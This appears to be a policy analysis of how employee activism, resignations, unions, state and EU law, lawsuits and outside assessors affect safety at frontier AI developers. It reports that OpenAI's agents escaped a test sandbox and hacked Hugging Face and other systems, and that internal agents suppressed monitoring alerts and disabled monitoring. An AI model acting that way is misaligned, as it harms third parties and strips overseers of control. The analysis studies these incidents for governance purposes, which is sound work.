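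The petitioners wanted James removed, but Google abolished the whole council, which they had not asked for. The council could only have given advice, so the loss may have been small. Still, it was an attempt to let outsiders examine Google's plans, and it ended before its first meeting. An executive who dislikes oversight might be happy to grant a petition like this one.

### The Superalignment resignations

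In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI smarter than people. Its new Superalignment team, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would lead the work. Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling for computing power. Fortune reported that month, based on several unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never given it the promised share.

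OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. In August, Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing power to safety efforts across the whole company. This promise was much looser than the original, which had committed the same percentage to a single research problem. The new version could cover anything OpenAI chose to call safety, including filters on products it already sold. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would let anyone check either promise, and Astral Codex Ten lists openness about computing among the things staff could still demand.

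Leike had been asking for something specific that OpenAI had already promised to the team he led. He couldn't make the company deliver, because it could keep training and selling models without his team. The public learned from his resignation that the company might not keep its promise, but his departure left fewer people inside who would insist on it.

### Military use in 2026

In February 2026, the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to lift its limits on military uses of Claude, and Anthropic refused. Staff at Google and OpenAI then published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The letter urged both companies to keep refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint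 Letter* counted 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI.

The letter was partly an attempt to solve a coordination problem. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the letter's claim that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in." A company that believes its rival will accept the contract has less reason to refuse it. Public signatures could at least show executives that staff at the rival were objecting too.

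It didn't keep the companies united. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately and said it respected the same limits. Two of its researchers publicly criticized the deal, according to WrittenlyHub, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over it. Within days Altman admitted that the company had rushed, and OpenAI added wording against the surveillance of Americans. Customers and journalists had complained as loudly as employees, so the staff deserve only part of the credit. Outsiders also can't easily check how the Pentagon uses the models.

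### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest joint action by staff at frontier developers so far, the statement "Pacing the Frontier", began on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. They argued that competition kept companies and countries from slowing down alone.

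akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the signatory list that day. It had 1,134 entries: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from smaller companies. The programmer Simon Willison gave a total of 1,324 a few days later. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a calculation, by Andrew Trask, of the share of staff who had signed by the first evening.

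| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff listed on LinkedIn (rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares are rough. The staff counts include salespeople and recruiters, so the proportion of researchers who signed was probably higher. The Google share is probably too high, because some signatories worked in other parts of Google. The 199 signatories would be about 0.1% of staff across Google's parent company, the base used for the Maven letter. The number at OpenAI later rose to 394, according to Korbak and colleagues. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

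Management needed little persuading to support the letter, so the companies' endorsements are poor evidence that staff changed their employers' minds. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 people on the saved list, nearly a quarter, had signed anonymously. Some may have worried about abuse online, but others presumably didn't trust their employers to welcome the letter for long.

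The organizers attracted senior signatories by asking for little. Mowshowitz points out that people could sign without wanting a slowdown now or agreeing on how great the danger was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, complained that the letter was too soft. He thought readers could take "emerging risks" to mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity. A blunter letter would probably have told the public more about what the signatories feared, but lost some of the names that made the public pay attention.

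The letter asked for government action, which has been slow. Gottheimer, a congressman, endorsed the letter a week after its publication (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September, Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and three other chief executives signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about internal and external audits. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that it was still unclear what form Congress's work on AI would take.

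### Jacob Coxon, exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organization that is getting worse. They can leave (exit) or try to change it (voice). A credible threat to leave makes a complaint more powerful, but the people who care most about quality often leave first, so the organization loses its best critics. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term risks at OpenAI had left, which fits this pattern.

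Jacob Coxon voiced his concerns at Anthropic before he left. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought Anthropic was more open about safety, and he signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he shared his concerns with his bosses and considered a job in safety, but decided that even safety work there "felt like being complicit in the race."

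He resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives." According to the Greek site Reporter, which relayed a Wall Street Journal article, he thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere but believed no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* ends with an appeal to other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

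Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him without leaving. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Staff rarely dissent so publicly, and his reply made it hard for Anthropic to argue that Coxon didn't understand the safety work.

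The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's post, which drew more than 100 million views, with getting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to support the same bill. The timing is consistent with that claim, and Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) also describes lawmakers reacting to the warnings from Anthropic insiders. But the Hugging Face attack had alarmed Congress before Coxon was known outside the industry, and a bill can gain sponsors without passing.

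Four days after Coxon resigned, Altman publicly promised outside evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI. The resignation may have made that promise more urgent, but so may the petition and the attack, and no document from the time has appeared that would distinguish their effects.

On 5 October, Coxon testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. He called for a slowdown in frontier development and said a city "kill switch" for rogue systems might help for a while but would not be enough, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Other proposals would give whistleblowers part of any fine and require outside validation of some systems before deployment in the city. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned it could subpoena them.

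Menin asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know the figure, and that not even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be acceptable. Advocates can now quote that public answer to OpenAI before its next launch. In Schumaker's terms, Coxon reached the access and agenda levels with legislators. There is no public evidence that his resignation changed how Anthropic trains or releases its models.

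Someone who quits publicly gains credibility, because they have given something up, and can say things that might get an employee fired. But they no longer see new test results and can no longer argue with the people who set launch dates. Coxon probably gained more than he lost, since he had been at Anthropic for four months and ran nothing there. Leike led a team and lost much more internal influence by leaving OpenAI, though he went on to similar work at Anthropic and signed the 2026 letter while there.

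Hirschman also saw that some exits are incomplete. A parent who moves a child to a private school still has to live in a town with worse public schools. Similarly, a researcher who resigns over a danger to everyone is still exposed to it, and so has a reason to keep campaigning. Fortune reported that several former OpenAI employees did this in 2025 by signing an appeal to attorneys general over the company's restructuring.

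### What a union could add

A union can keep pressing its demands after the news moves on and a petition ends. The best evidence that this affects safety comes from mining. In *Coal Mine Safety: Do Unions Make a Difference?* (2013), the legal scholar Alison Morantz compared union and nonunion underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010, adjusting for differences such as size. Unionization was associated with 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths.

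Union mines also reported more minor injuries and more injuries in total. Morantz suspected they were recording accidents that other mines left out, so she relied on deaths and serious injuries, which managers find harder to hide. Her study can't entirely rule out that union mines differed in some other way that made them safer. The estimate for deaths also varies widely depending on the method.

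Miners' unions are only loosely comparable to unions at AI developers. Collapsing roofs kill miners, so their union has an obvious reason to put safety first. Their contracts have often let a safety committee pull workers out of a dangerous area. Most of the people a dangerous model could harm don't work for its developer, and a staff union might care more about pay or the share price.

US law would give AI staff some protection even without a formal union. The National Labor Relations Act covers "concerted activity", in which two or more employees act together over their working conditions. The Act doesn't cover supervisors, which rules out many senior researchers. Astral Codex Ten argues that working conditions could include safety team staffing, audits, whistleblower rules and the automation of researchers' own jobs. Employees who went on strike purely because a model endangered the public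 would probably lose their protection against dismissal.

According to the post, this hardly matters because no developer would dare to fire dozens of researchers it can't replace. That may be true of dozens, but organizing usually starts with about three people, and few people would have predicted OpenAI's firing of three well-known safety researchers in October.

An Astral Codex Ten post suggests that staff at rival companies could make a deal when executives can't. For example, OpenAI's leaders might ask for a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because they expect Anthropic to build one first. Organized staff at each company could refuse to work on such a model if staff at the other company also refused. The post concedes that this might be borderline legal under competition law, and that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could build the model anyway. At least one group,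 the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff, is already helping employees who want to organize.

### Four conditions for success

Four conditions might explain why some of these efforts worked: the demand was specific, the group was large or irreplaceable, the leadership was divided or sympathetic, and the decision was still open. The table lists the facts needed to test these explanations.

| Case and demand | Signatures | Resignations | Leaders' earlier position | Response | Did it last? |
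| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Maven, 2018: end military work | About 4,000 (5%) | About 12 | Defended the contract | No renewal; weapons pledge | Until 2025 |
| Ethics council, 2019: remove one member | Over 2,000 (2%) | One council member | Had chosen her | Council dissolved | Yes |
| Superalignment, 2024: deliver promised computing | No petition | Both team leaders and others | Had made the promise | Team dissolved; looser promise | Nobody outside can check |
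| DeepMind letter, 2024: end military contracts | Nearly 200 (5% of unit) | None known | Wanted government work | No meaningful response | No change to last |
| Military use, 2026: refuse two uses | 573 at Google, 93 at OpenAI | At least one at OpenAI | Open to a deal | OpenAI signed, then amended | Hard to check |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026: government tools to pace AI | 1,324 by early August | None over the letter | Supportive | Companies endorsed it | Yes, but no federal law by December |

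A specific demand helps because executives can agree to it, as Google's did over Maven. But the DeepMind letter was just as specific and failed. Coxon made no very precise demand of Anthropic and still helped bring its representatives before a city council.

The number of employees who protest is, alone, a poor predictor of whether a company changes its decision. More than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter on AI in 2025 (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*), but they were fewer than one in a thousand of the company's roughly 1.5 million staff. Google gave up its ethics council over a petition signed by 2% of its workforce. OpenAI let Sutskever and Leike leave, although few researchers would have been harder to replace. The researchers whose concerns helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra did not need a petition because they had test results.

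Staff can win agreement more easily from sympathetic leaders, but that agreement may achieve less. Amodei and Altman both supported "Pacing the Frontier", which didn't ask either of them to slow down. Sutskever was one of OpenAI's founders and most senior scientists, but his team still didn't get its computing power. Google's executives had no evident sympathy for the petition against James, whom they had just appointed, yet they gave way within days.

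Staff objected to the Maven contract when it was coming up for renewal, a point at which a decision ought to be easier to change. But companies have also changed decisions they had already made. Google reversed course after announcing its council, and OpenAI amended a deal it had already signed. In February 2026, before OpenAI signed that deal, staff had asked it to refuse certain uses, but the company signed anyway.

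How much the company stood to lose by giving way fits these results better than any of the four conditions. Google lost almost nothing by dissolving a council that had never met, and OpenAI kept its Pentagon contract after changing the wording. The computing that the Superalignment team wanted was expensive, and OpenAI needed it for products. None of these petitions asked a developer to delay a model it was about to sell, so nobody yet knows how a company would respond if a tenth of its staff signed one that did.

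## What the law requires and how regulators enforce it

A legal duty can make it harder for a company to refuse a safety demand from its staff. This is partly because of fines, but other effects may matter more to someone inside the company.

Without a law, the researcher who wants two more weeks of misuse testing is asking the head of research to care more about safety and less about speed. If the company's published safety framework promises those tests before every launch, and state law requires the company to follow its framework, she can ask the legal department whether launching on 1 March would break the law. The lawyers don't report to the head of research, and they have professional duties of their own. If he launches against their advice, their email proves that he knew the legal risk. The person who signs the company's report to the regulator will probably also want to know whether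 the tests happened.

Directors also face more legal risk once the law requires their company to follow its framework. If they learn that staff are breaking it and do nothing, they have a much weaker defense if a shareholder sues them for failing in their duty of oversight.

In an early dispute of this kind in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). This was an alleged violation of California's SB 53, whereas a year earlier it would have been only a complaint about a broken promise. The Midas Project itself had no power to impose penalties.

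The weak point in enforcing these frameworks is that companies write them. If every specific sentence creates a legal risk, lawyers will advise executives to write vaguer ones. SB 53 limits this a little, because a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Advocates will at least learn of the change, though possibly after it has taken effect.

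### The state and EU laws compared

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than the earlier bill. SB 53's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely.

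The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how they can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and the Code's safety chapter |
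| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | Publish and follow a safety framework | Much the same | Write and follow a safety framework; assign responsibility for risks at every level, including the board |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | Not required, but the developer must disclose its use of outside assessors | Not required | Independent outside evaluation, with exceptions |
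| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it |
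| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

Illinois has a measure of its own, SB 315, which OpenAI has asked Congress to copy along with the California and New York laws.

SB 53 regulates developers' internal use of frontier models, even though it is a light-touch law. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the published framework must explain how the developer governs that use. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These rules matter because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage in July 2026.

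The EU code is more useful for identifying who is responsible. It calls for a developer to decide who oversees each kind of severe risk, who manages it, who monitors it and who checks that the others do this work. A researcher at a company that has followed this advice can take her objection to a named executive, who will find it harder to say that another department is responsible.

### Why the Hugging Face attack was not a reportable incident

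California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state that its agents had broken into another company, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law mostly requires developers to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED also reported that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

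That exclusion may be narrower than it sounds. The definition of an incident also covers a model using deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. OpenAI designed its July test to measure hacking and presumably didn't want its agents to defeat OpenAI's own security. The state could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, but it would still have to prove the deception and the greater risk.

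A later episode seems to fit the definition better. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents in use inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. If they did so during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. But the company is the first to judge whether an event qualifies, and a regulator can't dispute that judgment if it never learns of the event.

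Reported incidents may stay out of public view because developers notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not the public. KQED contrasts this with California's data breach rules, which require hacked companies to disclose breaches. When KQED published its article, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed escapes, and nobody could tell whether the others had had none or had not disclosed them.

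### What California alleges against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called the case the first by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims, and everything in the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* remains an allegation unless OpenAI has admitted it elsewhere.

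Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, while promising that it tested them under strict controls. He says the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. In the complaint, he also alleges attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases that held health information.

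The most widely repeated number in the case comes from the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In his public statement, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents," which could be misread as meaning 80 attacks of that size. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In some cases, an agent may have only briefly reached a website it should not have. The state argues that it can't say how serious the incidents were because OpenAI has refused to provide the details.

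On internal oversight, Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. He writes that in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI's August report already gives the state good evidence that staff missed warnings, but the state will need internal messages or testimony to show that anyone ignored them. The broader allegation, that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety, will be even harder to prove.

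The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. A public warning can therefore be used later as evidence of what people at the company knew, even if it changed nothing when staff signed it.

Bonta sued the foundation as well as the company. If the court issues an order against both, the people responsible for supervising OpenAI will have to obey it themselves rather than leave it to management.

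### The two legal claims

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state bases its claim under this law on OpenAI's allegedly misleading statements about safety and on OpenAI's agents' unauthorized access to other people's systems. To prove that the statements were fraudulent, the state needs to show that they were likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive or that a particular customer relied on them.

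The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that unreasonably interferes with the safety or property of a whole community, such as polluting a river. According to International Business Times UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The state doesn't have to argue that AI development as a whole does more harm than good.

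Nuisance claims have had mixed results in California. In a case that local governments started in 2000, an appeals court held three companies liable in 2017 for promoting lead paint for homes although they knew of the danger. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. In 2021 a trial judge rejected similar claims against four opioid makers because the governments suing them hadn't proved that the companies' marketing caused the harm. Cause should be easier to prove against OpenAI, which ran the computers its agents escaped from. The state may have more trouble showing that the testing threatened a considerable number of people, since the known victims are mostly organizations and no one has reported an injury.

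Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test and develop its models safely. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and restore money or property it gained unfairly. He is seeking a penalty of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation.

The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents against two defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. If it counted each time a misleading statement reached a customer, the total could be far higher. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts penalized Johnson & Johnson $1,250 for each misleading communication, and the company ended up owing $302 million.

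OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general.

Anthropic's disclosures about its own models support the first part of that reply, but they don't address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public. The disclosures could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. Courts give some weight to normal practice, but they can find that a whole industry was careless.

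### Why the state used older laws

Neither claim depends on SB 53. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the part of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a nuisance. SB 53 could still come into the case, because a violation of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

The older laws probably suited Bonta better because they don't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. They also cover ordinary security failures and misleading promises. SB 53 bans false statements only about catastrophic risk or a developer's compliance with its own framework, and it makes an exception for honest, reasonable mistakes. Most importantly, the older laws allow a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, while under SB 53 the attorney general can seek a fine but can't make a developer stop.

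Other states have made the same choice. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to users, making ten claims that included deceptive practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance, according to TNW's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. In October, eight more states sued over ChatGPT's effects on users.

General laws are poorly suited to preventing accidents because they usually apply after harm has occurred and don't specify in advance how many barriers a test environment needs. The researcher who wants more testing can't cite a section of nuisance law that requires two weeks of it. But if Bonta wins a detailed court order, the researcher could cite it, and executives who disobeyed it would risk punishment for contempt.

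### What a regulator needs

Regulators first need to be able to get documents, and the form of their demand matters, as it did in the months before the California lawsuit. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) that it had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was isolated. They asked the company to keep its records and halt high-risk tests, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. OpenAI could legally refuse to halt the tests, but anyone who deleted relevant records after receiving the letter would have struggled to justify it to a judge.

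On 24 August, Alabama announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in its investigation of OpenAI and Sam Altman (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served OpenAI with one at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Seven weeks later, California Attorney General Bonta alleged that OpenAI had answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. A state that thinks a company is stalling must ask a court to intervene, and the company can keep training models during the dispute.

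The European Commission has stronger powers on paper. Since August 2026, it has been able to request documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine a company up to 3% of its revenue for ignoring a formal request or giving false or incomplete answers. It can do this without first proving that the model was dangerous. An employee who sees her company preparing a misleading answer can tell its lawyers that the answer itself could be an offense.

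In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices and can compel companies to answer questions. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first act of deception. It usually negotiates an order that lasts for years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. An inquiry still helps internal advocates a little, because staff have to preserve relevant documents and executives know that outsiders may read them.

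Regulators also need staff who can understand what they receive. According to Johnson, METR testified to Congress that many developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or restrain the models with written instructions. It takes an engineer with access to the system, not just a lawyer reading a safety report, to judge whether the monitor would catch an escape. Under SB 53, incident reports go to an agency that mostly handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes. The EU's AI Office has technical staff, and the Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

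Independence is harder to secure. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. State officials therefore have a financial reason to keep these companies happy, though Bonta still sued OpenAI. The Commission depends less on the companies' money, but it has to consider that the US government may treat a large fine on an American developer as a trade dispute.

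Only the Commission can order a developer to take a model off the market. Even that power would have been of limited use in July, since the Act mainly covers models that a company places on the European market. A recall might also come too late if the developer has already published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can keep a copy.

### What the fines amount to

Consider a developer with annual revenue of $67.8 billion, which Anthropic would earn at its third-quarter rate. California's maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.0015% of that, or roughly eight minutes of revenue. New York's $3 million maximum for a later violation is 23 minutes of revenue. The EU's 3% maximum is just over $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

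By comparison, a two-week delay would cost this company about $130 million, on the earlier assumption that a new model would raise sales by 5%. An executive who thinks only about money would release the model on time even if a California fine were certain, because the state would need to prove about 130 separate violations before the fines matched the cost of the delay.

Under the EU law, the same executive should wait if breaking the rules carries more than about a 6.4% chance of the maximum $2.03 billion fine, because the expected fine would then exceed $130 million. This calculation is optimistic because regulators rarely impose the maximum, especially on a first offender, and a company can spend years appealing. If the likely fine were a tenth of the maximum, the chance of punishment would have to be about 64%.

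Executives dislike breaking the law mostly for reasons other than these penalties. A proven violation helps other people sue and may put contracts with banks and governments at risk. A public company may also have to explain the violation to investors. SB 53's small fine could therefore have a larger effect than its size suggests, but this depends on somebody proving a violation.

### The White House Accord

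On 29 September 2026, six chief executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted internal controls, a committee of directors to oversee them and an outside auditor. SB 53 doesn't require such a committee or auditor. But the accord is voluntary, and no regulator can fine a company that ignores it.

The committee would change little at OpenAI or Anthropic, which already have safety committees. It could matter more at Alphabet and Meta, which listed no such committee up to 2025. An auditor might be useful at any company, provided the company can't choose a friendly one and keep the report secret. Staff at the six companies can ask who will receive the auditor's findings and whether the committee can act on them without the chief executive's agreement.

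A voluntary promise can have some legal force. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, and no such auditor exists, the FTC or a state can sue it for deception. Part of Bonta's case against OpenAI is a claim of this kind. The danger for advocates is that a cautious legal department may respond to his complaint by promising less in public.

### Attempts to replace the state laws

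Congress could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a federal law, which is called pre-emption. A 2025 proposal would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Bonta and others campaigned against it, according to the California Attorney General's Office, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect the following month.

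OpenAI has been more conciliatory. While SB 53 was before the legislature, the company sent a letter asking California not to duplicate requirements in the EU code (OpenAI, 2025). By June 2026, it was proposing that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then stop states from adding their own, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism." The proposal would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models.

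The argument for this is that one national rule would also cover developers that would otherwise move, and would spare companies from writing several slightly different reports about the same model. The objection is that Congress acts more slowly than the technology changes. Two months after that proposal, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California could not have done so if OpenAI's own plan had already been law.

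The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that it wasn't clear whether the changes could pass in time. In September, OpenAI also backed four other California bills, including ones on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Supporting a bill requires much less of a company than obeying a law, but it does give staff a useful argument. If executives have told legislators that every developer should do something, they will struggle to explain why their own company isn't already doing it.

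Reuters reported in November that some members of Congress were proposing independent security audits for the most powerful models. By December, Congress had passed neither an audit requirement nor a law overriding SB 53. A later federal law that pre-empted only state laws written for AI would cancel SB 53 but leave lawsuits like Bonta's alone. If it also pre-empted general laws when a state applies them to AI, it could block both.

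### Do inspections work, or do they just produce paperwork?

The best evidence that enforcement can improve safety comes from a natural experiment in California, where the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some companies in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

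Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The economists found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales or were more likely to go out of business. Because inspections were assigned at random, the result can't easily be explained by careful managers inviting inspectors in.

Safety is harder to inspect and measure at an AI developer than at a sawmill, where inspectors can recognize an unguarded blade and injuries are common enough to count. There is no agreed checklist for containing a frontier model, and the worst accidents would be rare. The inspectors in the study also visited the workplace and could penalize violations they found. SB 53 provides for no visits, so the study's 9.4% figure isn't evidence for a law that mostly requires companies to publish documents.

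Critics of such laws fear they will produce compliance departments that are good at writing documents but have little contact with the people training models. The safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft showed that this kind of failure does happen. Paperwork can even reduce safety if it takes time from the few staff who understand the tests, or if executives treat a completed form as proof of safety.

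Research on pollution is more encouraging about laws that make companies write their own plans. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied US states that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals but didn't require them to carry out the plans. Factories in those states cut their releases by roughly 30% more than comparable factories elsewhere. While writing the plans, managers may have found savings they wanted to make anyway. The effect seems to have faded after about six years, perhaps because the factories had already made the cheap improvements.

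SB 53 goes further than those laws by requiring companies to follow what they write. But two more weeks of testing won't save a company money, so planning alone probably won't lead managers to add it. If the company's lawyers ask for the test logs and an hour with the people who ran the tests before they sign a report to the state, they can help the researcher make the case for more testing. She will probably need help from someone outside the company who can ask for the logs if the lawyers want only a sentence confirming that testing took place.

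## Outside assessors inside the company

A board committee can hold back a dangerous model only if it learns about the danger, and most of what it reads comes from the company's own staff. Regulators and campaigners also rely mostly on information from the company. For example, the figure of 80 incidents in California's lawsuit came from OpenAI.

Outside experts can check what a company says about itself. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let some of them test early versions of its models before release. Those tests can show what a model is able to do, but not whether staff ignored an alarm while training it. An assessor can find that out only by working inside the company for a while, with access to some of its systems and staff. Developers call such people embedded assessors.

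### What makes an assessor independent

An assessor who depends on the company's fees has a reason to please it. Refusing fees weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, because the company can still decline to invite a critical assessor back.

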